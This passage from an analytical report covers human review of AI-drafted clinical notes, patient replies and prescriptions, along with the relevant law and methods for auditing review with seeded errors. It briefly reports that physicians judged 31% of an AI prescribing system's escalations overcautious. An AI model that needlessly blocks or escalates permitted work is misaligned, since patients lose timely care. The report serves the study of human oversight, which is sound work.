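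Finding a polyp on a screen is a different skill from deciding what to tell a patient, so the size of the decline in one can't be assumed for the other. The finding is still a good reason to look for a similar decline among people who review drafts. A hospital could ask clinicians to answer a few messages a month without a draft, and have colleagues rate those replies without knowing when they were written. This would take each clinician a few minutes and keep them in practice for days when the software fails. Trainees may need more of this than experienced doctors, because they could otherwise start editing drafts before they have learned to write a good reply themselves.

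### Weaker memory of patients

AHRQ warns that clinicians may remember less about patients if a scribe writes the notes. This would be an example of what psychologists call the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it.

In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), several primary care physicians said they had more trouble remembering what they had discussed with patients when they used an AI scribe. One could normally read an old note and recall the visit within 15 seconds, but not with the scribe's notes. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, a few users also said the AI summaries did not help them recall the consultation. Neither study tested memory directly.

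If the effect is real, it could make review less reliable, because the physicians in these interviews relied on memory to correct the drafts. A doctor who reviews notes in the evening, after a day of not writing anything down, may no longer remember a symptom that the scribe left out. Reviewing each note right after the visit would be a simple precaution. Doctors may also lose the time they save during a visit to extra reading at the next one, which studies of time per note would not measure.

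### Longer notes and errors that carry forward

O'Kane and colleagues found several studies in which clinicians spent less time on notes but the notes got longer. They consider it unresolved whether the extra length makes the record more complete or is "note bloat", text that makes the important facts harder to find.

AI models increasingly both read and write patient records, so a mistake that a reviewer leaves in one note can carry over into the next. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with 300 hospital patients' records that predate language models. They had one model add summaries to each record and another write an account of the hospital stay from the expanded record. For comparison, they added the same amount of copied human-written text to the original records.

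The AI summaries made the later accounts slightly worse. When AI text made up half of the record, an AI judge scored accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when excerpts copied from human notes made up that half. That difference is about half the normal variation between repeated runs of the same model, but a measure of overlap with the doctors' own text fell for all seven models tested. Rewording human notes with AI had no such effect, so the problem was the summaries' content, not their AI-sounding prose.

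In another experiment, Liu and colleagues planted a diagnosis that the record did not support and worded it as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models almost always presented the diagnosis as a possibility rather than a fact. Standard quality scores did not detectably change.

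A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged only 14 of the planted diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those carried over into the new account, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers planted the errors and no real patient was affected, so the study can't show how often this happens in hospitals. It does suggest that reviewers should delete an unsupported "possible" diagnosis even when the wording seems too cautious to do harm.

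## Who answers for a reviewed text: law and professional rules

Laws on AI-written health text mostly specify who must check it, or which duties a hospital can skip once someone has. They include much less detail on how good the check must be, leaving that largely to professional standards and the courts.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030 covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's health. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), the official text, requires each message to include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end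 of an audio message. Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters don't need one.

Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption by amendment (Medical Board of California, 2024). The law does not define "reviewed" or require a signature, a minimum time, a comparison with the patient's record or evidence that the reviewer can catch errors. The reviewer doesn't have to know the patient and can be someone other than a doctor, since the law's definition of a provider includes other licensed health professions.

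A licensing board could still decide that a clinician who clicks "send" without reading the draft doesn't qualify for the exemption. But a clinician who reads a fluent draft once, without opening the patient's record, plausibly does.

To see the incentive this creates, suppose a clinic has 1,000 drafted replies, 50 of which contain a consequential error. Reading a 100-word draft once takes about 25 seconds, and checking it against the record might take two minutes. Suppose also that clinicians correct a third of the faulty drafts when they only read them, as in the simulation with patient messages, and 60% when they check the record. The table assumes a wage of $120 an hour and that reviewers introduce no new errors.

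| What the clinic does | Clinician time | Wage cost | Faulty replies sent | Notice and contact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the drafts unread | None | $0 | 50 | Required |
| Has a clinician read each draft once | 6.9 hours | $833 | 33 | Not required |
| Has a clinician check each draft against the record | 33.3 hours | $4,000 | 20 | Not required |

The exemption does some good if it leads a clinic to have someone read drafts it would otherwise send unread. But under AB 3030 the clinic gains nothing further by spending another $3,167 on checks that would prevent 13 more faulty replies. Patients whose clinician only reads the drafts also receive 33 faulty replies with no notice that AI wrote them and no instructions for contacting someone.

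The incentive to avoid the disclosure notice by reviewing messages may be weak, because disclosing AI use lowered satisfaction among Duke's patients by only a few percentage points. Fear of a malpractice claim probably matters more to most clinics. A clinic can also disclose AI use voluntarily, as UC San Diego did in 2023 even for replies that physicians had edited. Legislators could remove the incentive by requiring the notice whether or not anyone has reviewed the message.

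### A newer California law on professional judgment

AB 3030 appears to remain in force, because a newer law, AB 1979, describes its notice requirement as existing law. The newer law also prohibits health facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a professional licence (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they are signed.

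This makes sending unreviewed drafts riskier. An automatic appointment reminder would still be acceptable, but an unreviewed message that diagnosed a patient's rash might break the new law even with an AB 3030 notice at the top.

AB 1979 also requires facilities to take "reasonable steps" so that a licensed provider can still exercise independent judgment when decision-support software informs a patient's care. A stricter earlier version, described in the Medical Board of California's May *Legislative Analysis* (2026), would have required facilities to ensure that a professional actually exercised that judgment "when reviewing and approving" a clinical decision. Clinical decisions included educating patients about their care and writing documents that required professional expertise, so it would have covered many of the texts that AI now drafts. Opponents included the California Hospital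 Association and Epic, whose software drafts replies at UC San Diego.

The final law therefore protects clinicians' opportunity to use their own judgment but does not require proof that they used it. A doctor with 25 seconds per draft can still, in principle, reject one. A regulator would have to decide whether a hospital that set that pace had taken reasonable steps.

### Machine translation under Section 1557

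US federal regulations require human review of important translations and do not let organisations attach a notice instead. The regulations fall under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes. The National Health Law Program (2024) describes the regulations as covering virtually every organisation in the US health care system.

Under the official text in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

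- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions with medicine doses would clearly qualify, while a notice about holiday opening hours probably wouldn't.

The rule sets a standard for the reviewer but not for the review, so it requires no signature, minimum time or line-by-line comparison. Being bilingual does not by itself qualify someone. For the related role of interpreter, Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services* explains that a person must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages and follow professional ethics.

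Unlike AB 3030, the regulations also require an accurate result. If a translator approves the wrong dose, the hospital has obtained the required review but may still have breached its duty to provide accurate language assistance.

Translators and clinicians catch different errors. A translator can notice that the Spanish version of "once a day" kept the English word "once", which means "eleven" in Spanish, but may not notice that the English draft named the wrong medicine. A hospital that uses AI to write and translate instructions therefore needs both kinds of reviewer. In California, a translator's approval would not remove the need for the AB 3030 notice unless the translator was also a licensed provider, and a doctor who can't read Vietnamese can't properly review the Vietnamese version.

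The rule on machine translation may not cover a reply that a model writes directly in Spanish, with no English original. The US health department describes machine translation as automated translation "between various languages", according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, and such a reply may not be a translation. The risk to the patient is much the same, so a hospital would be wise to have a qualified person review the reply anyway.

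The translation requirement was still in the official text on 20 July 2026. In June, HHS announced that it would not enforce parts of the 2024 regulations that a court had struck down, but those parts concerned gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination*.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, in its 2024 wording, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or disregard it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

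These articles come closer than the American rules to requiring a reviewer who can catch errors. But they describe the conditions for good oversight without setting a minimum detection rate or requiring anyone to sign each text. A hospital could train its doctors, give them a way to reject drafts, and meet much of the requirement without learning how many errors the doctors miss.

None of this was binding yet in December 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and set new dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

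Many text tools will probably never come under Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, treat a tool's intended purpose as an important factor in classifying it. One of the draft's examples, highlighted by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is software that decides the order in which an emergency department sees patients. Braidwood (2026) concludes in *Is your ambient scribe high-risk under the EU AI Act?* that scribes that only transcribe and summarise are generally not high-risk. Braidwood runs GLACIS, a company with a commercial interest in AI compliance, so this is not a neutral legal opinion.

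| Tool | Probable status | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only transcribes and summarises visits | Generally not high-risk | Does not apply |
| Tool that writes general health leaflets | Probably not high-risk | Does not apply |
| Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency | High-risk as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Tool that drafts diagnoses or treatment advice and is a medical device requiring outside assessment | High-risk as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

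Tools that draft portal replies are harder to classify. Software that turns a doctor's brief answer into polite prose is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. A tool that suggests an x-ray or a dose for a particular patient looks more like a medical device. If it is one, the Act's requirements apply in addition to the existing device rules (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*).

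Products already in use may stay outside the rules for longer. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the requirements will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes substantially after the relevant date, and the regulation doesn't explain what counts as substantial. A European hospital that wants its supplier to support proper oversight before 2028 should require it in the contract.

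Article 50 of the Act contains an exemption for publishers similar to California's. In its 2024 wording, the article requires disclosure when AI generates text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Editorial responsibility gives readers someone to hold accountable, but Article 50 sets no standard for the review either.

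### What professional bodies expect

Medical regulators generally hold the clinician responsible for using AI properly. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, adopted a policy in April 2024 stating that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any resulting harm. As Ashoo notes, the policy accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation. The physician still has to interpret the output and justify the clinical decision. The policy advises state boards and is not itself a law.

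According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (August 2026), AI may not practise medicine under existing state law. Physicians may use it, but they must treat patients with the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful physicians would use in the same circumstances.

This standard can require more than AB 3030 does. In the case of the drafted reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach virus, a doctor who read the draft once and sent it might be exempt from the notice requirement. The same doctor might still have treated the child negligently if a careful doctor would have recognised the emergency.

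Comparing a doctor with other careful doctors is also difficult, because most physicians in the simulation missed that error and a defendant could argue that missing it was normal. The family's lawyer could answer that the signs were in the parent's message, and that a careful doctor would have recognised them without a misleading draft. A court would have to decide whether to judge the doctor as someone answering a message or as someone checking a machine's answer. The first seems fairer to the patient, who asked for medical advice and had no say in how the clinic produced it.

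NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes also expects clinicians to check what the software produces. But it warns NHS organisations that they may still be liable for claims arising from the use of these products, so the clinician is not the only party at risk. The guidance also treats software that summarises a consultation, rather than only transcribing it, as likely to be a medical device, so a hospital can't assume that a scribe falls outside the device rules just because a doctor reads every note.

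### Who pays if a reviewed text causes harm

If a doctor sends the "stomach virus" reply and the child is seriously harmed, the family might sue the doctor, the hospital that chose the software, and its developer. California law bars defendants who developed or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the developer might argue that the doctor's failure to correct the draft was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier party of legal responsibility. If a court agreed, the developer could escape liability because the doctor was supposed to catch the error.

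In many cases, AB 2575 would have stopped a developer from avoiding all blame by arguing that a clinician should have stepped in. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), applied to anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed an AI system that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. These defendants could still have shown that the clinician was partly at fault, or that they had clearly warned the hospital about the system's limitations, so courts could have divided the blame. An AI scribe that only recorded a visit would probably have been outside the bill's scope.

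The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presented it as a way to hold corporations accountable. A coalition of physicians, hospitals and health plans opposed it, objecting in a letter published by the California Hospital Association that workers could override the software without supervision, which might harm patients. The coalition also argued that health professionals already "retain full oversight and responsibility". That argument reassures patients that a human is in charge, but it also places responsibility on the people who may have had the least say in choosing the software or setting the pace of review.

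Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. In his veto message, he objected to a provision that would have protected workers from retaliation if they overrode an AI system or relied on it. He thought this would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that he did not discuss the bill's liability provision in the message.

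The veto leaves developers free to make the superseding-cause argument, but courts don't have to accept it. Someone else's negligence is generally less likely to relieve a defendant of liability if the defendant could have foreseen it. Evidence that physicians often miss errors in AI drafts makes it harder for a developer to argue that such a mistake was unforeseeable.

A proposed class action filed against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025 alleges that an AI scribe recorded more than 100,000 patients without proper consent. It also alleges that false statements of consent appeared in medical records, according to Braidwood's 2026 guide, *Is Ambient AI Scribe High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*. If so, any clinicians who signed those notes approved statements they were well placed to recognise as false. But the case is about recording patients, so it is unlikely to settle who should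 pay when a doctor approves wrong medical advice.

### Whether the clinician should be the safeguard

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, an essay in The BMJ, that relying on clinicians to review AI output shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. It works only if busy clinicians can reliably find the errors complex systems make while also caring for patients, an assumption the essay calls "fragile".

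The essay begins with a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the warning could lead to unnecessary care. A doctor who overrides it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and risks liability if the AI turns out to be right.

Text can create the same problem. Suppose a draft tells a patient with a mild headache to go to the emergency department, and the doctor thinks this is unnecessary. If the software keeps the original draft, a lawyer could later show that the doctor deleted a warning that proved correct. Leaving the warning in is legally safer for the doctor, even if it sends many patients to hospital unnecessarily. Fear of liability may therefore make reviewers less willing to correct an overcautious draft.

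Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend the clinician's responsibility in a 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes it at length. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they argue that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because it depends on the patient's goals and on which risks the patient should accept. They say that good doctors often depart from the technically correct answer, and that someone has to take responsibility for that choice. They argue that AI can't take that responsibility, however accurate it becomes, because it has nothing to lose.

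The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Parsons and Rodman think a clinician really owns a decision only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". Toro-Tobon and colleagues doubt that clinicians have the time and attention to do that for every output. A doctor who approves drafts after a quick reading has a stake in the outcome but may not have reasoned much about the decision. If so, the doctor would not really own it by Parsons and Rodman's test.

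Toro-Tobon and colleagues focus on reviewers as a defence against faulty software, while Parsons and Rodman focus on decisions that would remain difficult even if the software made no mistakes. Having a stake in the result may encourage a doctor to weigh those decisions carefully, but it doesn't give the doctor the time or information needed to spot a fabrication. In one simulation, junior clinicians were no better at finding errors when the stakes were higher.

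A sensible division of responsibility would depend on who could best have prevented the error. The physician at UC San Diego had to decide whether the 1.75 mg dose suited the patient, and should answer for that decision. When the AI scribe at UC Davis produced a made-up instruction to take aspirin, its developer was better placed to reduce such errors, although the doctor who had just seen the patient should also have caught this one. If a hospital gives doctors too little time to check drafts, it should share the blame for the errors they miss.

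A hospital's contract can, for example, require the developer to investigate fabrications and pay part of any resulting claim. The patient can still sue the doctor, but the contract can stop the developer from leaving the doctor and hospital to pay for a fault in its software. The hospital can also let clinicians reject any draft without justifying the decision, and give them enough time to do so.

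## Deciding how much to review and testing whether it works

How much time reviewers need depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how much harm a mistake could do. A hospital can work this out for its own texts:

1. Sort the texts into classes by the worst harm a mistake could plausibly cause.
2. Audit a random sample of drafts in each class, before anyone edits them, to estimate p, the share with a consequential error.
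3. Plant known errors in drafts to measure the detection rate, d. Compare sound drafts with their edited versions to measure the spoiling rate, f.
4. For each class, calculate how many errors reviewers remove, how many they add and how long this takes.
5. Choose full review, review of the riskier drafts only, or a sample audit.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 whenever the model, the prompt or the source documents change.

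Until it has these numbers, the hospital should review every text in any class where a mistake could hurt someone.

### A worked example

The table uses illustrative figures to compare a model that gets 5% of drafts wrong with one that gets 0.5% wrong. Suppose clinicians paid $120 an hour review 1,000 drafts, repair a third of the faulty ones, as physicians did in the simulation with patient messages, and introduce no errors of their own. Reviewing each draft takes 27.9 seconds, the eye surgeons' average in *Editing with AI*.

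| | p = 5% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 50 | 5 |
| Errors caught | About 17 | About 1.7 |
| Faulty texts sent | About 33 | About 3.3 |
| Review time | 7.75 hours | 7.75 hours |
| Time per error caught | About 28 minutes | About 4.7 hours |
| Wage cost per error caught | $56 | $558 |

The time per error caught is the time per draft divided by pd, so it rises tenfold when errors become ten times rarer. A doctor could see 14 patients for 20 minutes each in 4.7 hours. That time is well worth spending to catch a missed case of diabetic ketoacidosis, but it is hard to justify for a correction about when to wash your hair after surgery.

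The example takes its review time from one group of doctors and its error detection rate from another, and a hospital should replace both with its own measurements. Reviewers who open the patient's record will take longer and should catch more errors.

### When review does more harm than good

The example also assumes that the spoiling rate, f, is zero. Review lowers the error rate only if f is less than pd / (1 − p).

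With p at 5% and d at one third, the limit for f is about 1.75%, or one sound draft in 57. With p at 0.5%, it drops to about 0.17%, or one in 600. If clinicians introduce consequential errors into more sound drafts than that, patients receive more faulty texts than they would without review.

This rule treats every error as equally harmful. Accounting for severity means multiplying pd by the average harm of the errors reviewers remove, and (1 − p)f by the average harm of those they add. If p is 0.5%, d is one third and f is 0.5%, review raises the number of faulty texts per 1,000 from 5 to about 8.3. But if the model's errors are ten times as harmful as those the reviewers add, total harm still falls by about a quarter.

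Reviewers with the same detection rate, d, can also remove different amounts of harm, because some errors are more severe than others. Suppose 45 of the 50 faulty drafts each contain a mild error with a harm of 1, and the other five each contain a grave error with a harm of 20. A reviewer who catches 17 mild errors removes 12% of the total harm. One who catches 12 mild errors and all five grave ones removes 77%. Both have a detection rate of 34%, so a hospital should measure d separately for grave errors.

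Average quality scores can hide the same difference. At UC Davis Health, Taylor and colleagues scored AI-written notes out of 4 and deducted 0.2 for each point of severity. A note with one error of the highest severity, such as wrongly telling a patient to stay on the same dose of metformin, would still have scored 3.

### How many drafts to audit

An auditor, like a reviewer, needs the patient's record or a recording of the visit. The UC Davis estimate of 5.3%, based on 356 notes, has a 95% interval of roughly 3.4% to 8.2%, though the interval is probably somewhat wider because each physician rated several notes. The estimate is precise enough for this purpose because it clearly distinguishes a rate of 5% from one of 0.5%.

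Showing that errors are rare requires a large sample. If 1% of drafts were faulty, an auditor would have about a 5% chance of finding no faulty drafts in a sample of 300. Finding no errors in 300 drafts is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%. For other samples with no errors, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of drafts, so it falls to 0.5% with 600 drafts and 0.1% with 3,000.

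Those limits hold only if auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean audit of 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%. A second, independent auditor helps show how many errors the first missed. If one finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 5 are the same, they have found 13 between them, but the estimated total is 16 (10 × 8 / 5). That estimate is probably too low, because both auditors will tend to spot the obvious errors.

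The precision of an audit depends mostly on how many texts it covers, and very little on their share of the total. In a clinic with 1,000 texts a month, a monthly audit of 5% covers only 50. If 1% of texts were faulty, a sample of that size would contain no faulty texts in about six months out of ten.

Recording an assessment need not take long. UC Davis physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter each one, not counting the time to read the draft. Yet most assessed fewer than the 20 notes they were asked to, despite repeated reminders. A hospital that wants 300 audited drafts should probably pay someone to audit them.

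### Measuring detection with seeded errors

The errors a hospital plants to measure d, called seeded errors, should resemble those the audit found. The UC Davis physicians recorded 23 serious errors in their 19 faulty notes. A set of 60 seeded errors in the same proportions would have about 24 fabrications, 18 omissions, 13 garbled or misattributed remarks, and 5 cases of bias. To seed an omission, someone deletes a sentence the reader needs.

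If reviewers catch 20 of the 60, d is 33%, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 46%. The hospital would know that its reviewers probably miss more than half of such errors, but not whether they catch 25% or 40%. If it then added a machine checker, for example, it would need about 140 seeded errors before the change and 140 after to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 33% to 50%.

Sixty errors are also too few to judge individual reviewers. If 20 reviewers get three each, a reviewer who normally catches a third of errors would miss all three about 30% of the time. The hospital should still spread the errors widely, because testing only two or three people would not show how well the service as a whole performs.

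Seeded errors should be rare enough that reviewers don't start to expect them. Sixty in 3,000 drafts is 2%, which is reasonable if 5% of drafts are faulty anyway. If only 0.5% are faulty, adding sixty would make errors five times as common as usual. Reviewers might then read more carefully, and the measured d would be too high.

Before the test, the hospital should decide what counts as catching a planted mistake. A reviewer who edits another sentence but leaves the mistake in has missed it. Replies that the reviewer rewrites from scratch should be counted separately, because the reviewer may have removed the mistake without noticing it.

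To measure f, an auditor has to check whether reviewers' changes to sound drafts introduced any consequential errors. Seeded errors can't measure it. Showing that f is below 0.17% would take about 1,800 sound drafts with no such error, but the auditor has to read only the ones reviewers changed, because unchanged drafts can't contain new errors. If reviewers edit a quarter of drafts, roughly what the eye surgeons did when they edited directly, that is about 450 drafts.

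### Keeping planted errors away from patients

The safest test uses invented patients, or old messages that clinicians have already answered, though reviewers may realise that it is a test. Planting errors in live drafts gives a more realistic figure, but the hospital then needs several safeguards:

- Staff plant errors only in non-urgent messages.
- The software stores the original draft and never releases the seeded one. When the reviewer presses "send", nothing goes out. The screen reveals the planted error, whether or not the reviewer caught it, and shows the original draft for a real review.
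- If the software can't confirm that a text is free of planted errors, it holds the text back.
- Seeded text stays out of the patient's record, pharmacy orders and any other program that reads drafts.
- One named person keeps the list of planted errors and checks every day that the software has withdrawn each one and that the patient has received a proper reply.

Someone should try to break these controls with dummy accounts before the first real message.

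Blocking the message doesn't remove every risk. If a seeded draft wrongly says that a patient has no allergies, the doctor might phone in a prescription before pressing "send". The most dangerous errors are therefore better tested in a simulation, even though the test will be less realistic.

Reviewers should know that the hospital plants errors, and should agree to it, but they shouldn't know when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers may start hunting for planted errors or stop using drafts.

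### Giving risky texts more review

With these measurements, a hospital can set a different level of review for each class of text. It might start with something like this:

| Possible harm | Examples | Starting level of review |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Changes to medicines, discharge instructions, new symptoms | A clinician checks every draft against the record before release |
| Moderate | Routine advice on recovery | A clinician reads every draft before release and opens the record if something looks doubtful |
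| Slight | Parking, opening hours, what to bring | Staff audit a random sample |

Tiered review can catch more errors in less time if the drafts are sorted well by risk. In the worked example, clinicians read all 1,000 drafts in 7.75 hours and caught about 17 of the 50 faulty ones. If they instead spent two minutes on each of the 200 riskiest drafts and sent the other 800 unread, the review would take 6.7 hours. Suppose they caught 60% of the faulty drafts they read. They would catch 24 if the risky group included 40 of the faulty drafts, but only 15 if it included 25, which is fewer than they caught by skimming everything. Tiered review matches or beats skimming only if the sorting puts at least 28 of the 50 faulty drafts in the risky group.

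Sorting messages is hard because patients may raise several subjects in one message. A refill request may mention chest tightness in its last line, and software that sorts by the first line would put it in the wrong class. The patient would then have no reviewer, which is worse than a hurried one. A sensible rule is to classify a message by the most serious thing in it and move doubtful cases up a class.

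The hospital also has to audit the lowest class for texts that don't belong there. If it finds none in a sample of 300, up to 1% could still be in the wrong class, which would be 100 texts a month for a service that sends 10,000.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

Utah has published a plan for reducing review in stages. In January 2026 it launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The system asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Although it mainly produces decisions rather than text, the state also has to decide when doctors can stop checking its output.

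The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A fact sheet from the same office describes a similar agreement, limited to psychiatric medicines, with a company called Legion.

| Stage | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients: physicians review each decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy | First 250 requests: review before release, with over 98% agreement |
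| 2 | Next 1,000 patients: physicians review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 requests: review afterwards, with over 99% agreement |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample |

Press accounts give slightly different terms for Doctronic. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine.

Doctronic's agreement lists the measures to track, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks, but without a number agreed in advance, people can argue about what counts as a miss. Legion's terms are better in this respect.

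Even Legion's pass marks are weaker than they look. Four disagreements in 250 requests would be a pass, but is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 4%. More importantly, agreement measures accuracy only if the physicians notice errors. If 5% of the AI's decisions were faulty and physicians spotted a third of those, they would object to about 1.7% of decisions, and the system would still be expected to meet the 98% mark. Seeded errors would show whether high agreement came from a good system or from inattentive reviewers.

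In May, the state published results for Doctronic's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. They thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious.

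A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This method favors the system, because reviewing only the objections a second time could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also have sent some of the approved renewals to a second physician. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review.

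The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is reassuring about ordinary differences of opinion, but two reviewers can also agree because both missed the same problem.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The report rated the disagreements between physicians and the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, and said there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

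The pilot hasn't yet shown what happens when physicians stop reviewing. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only afterwards, asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that in July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after launch. The founders had hoped for tens of thousands of patients in the first year, so they must have expected to pass the first 250 quickly.

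Doctronic's stages count patients from the start of the pilot. They don't return to full review after a change to the system, which is a serious gap. One of the founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have judged many escalations overcautious. A system that escalates less may also let more unsuitable renewals through, and the 91% was measured under the old settings. The count should restart from zero after such a change.

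Utah is extending the approach to riskier decisions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Nolla Health system that writes patients' first prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review. Doctronic's agreement did not cover new prescriptions.

A draft state law would limit what Utah's providers can call review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that, under the November draft, a clinician must evaluate each output before it reaches the patient and be able to reject it. Sample checks and checks after release would not count, nor would review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time. The later stages of both pilots would not meet this standard, so such systems could run only under a special agreement with the state. The draft would also make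 hospitals record which version of each tool is running, which they need to know to repeat their tests after an update.

### Signs that review is failing

Seeded tests take months to produce a result. In the meantime, a hospital can watch for warning signs in its software logs and complaints.

- **Approval within seconds.** Someone who approves a 100-word draft in five seconds hasn't read it all. The share of drafts that each reviewer approves in under ten seconds is more useful than the average time, which a few slow reviews can raise.
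- **Almost no editing.** Reviewers can't repair a draft without changing or replacing it. If an audit shows that 5% of drafts are faulty and reviewers change only 2%, then d can't be higher than 40%.
- **Large differences between reviewers.** These matter most when the reviewers handle similar texts. The number of notes per physician at UC Davis ranged from 10 to 809, and an average based on 10 notes means little.
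- **Complaints about approved texts.** Patients, pharmacists and colleagues will notice only some of the errors. If one faulty text in ten leads to a complaint, the 33 in the worked example would produce about three. Staff need both the draft and the final version to tell whether the model or the reviewer made the mistake.

A hospital should make sure it can get the editing logs before it signs a contract, because technical problems left UC Davis without editing data for most of its notes.

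Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, such as a run of simple messages. When one appears, the hospital can audit more of that reviewer's approved texts and plant more errors in that type of draft. If these checks show that reviewers are catching fewer errors, the hospital should give them fewer drafts per hour or go back to having clinicians write those replies themselves.
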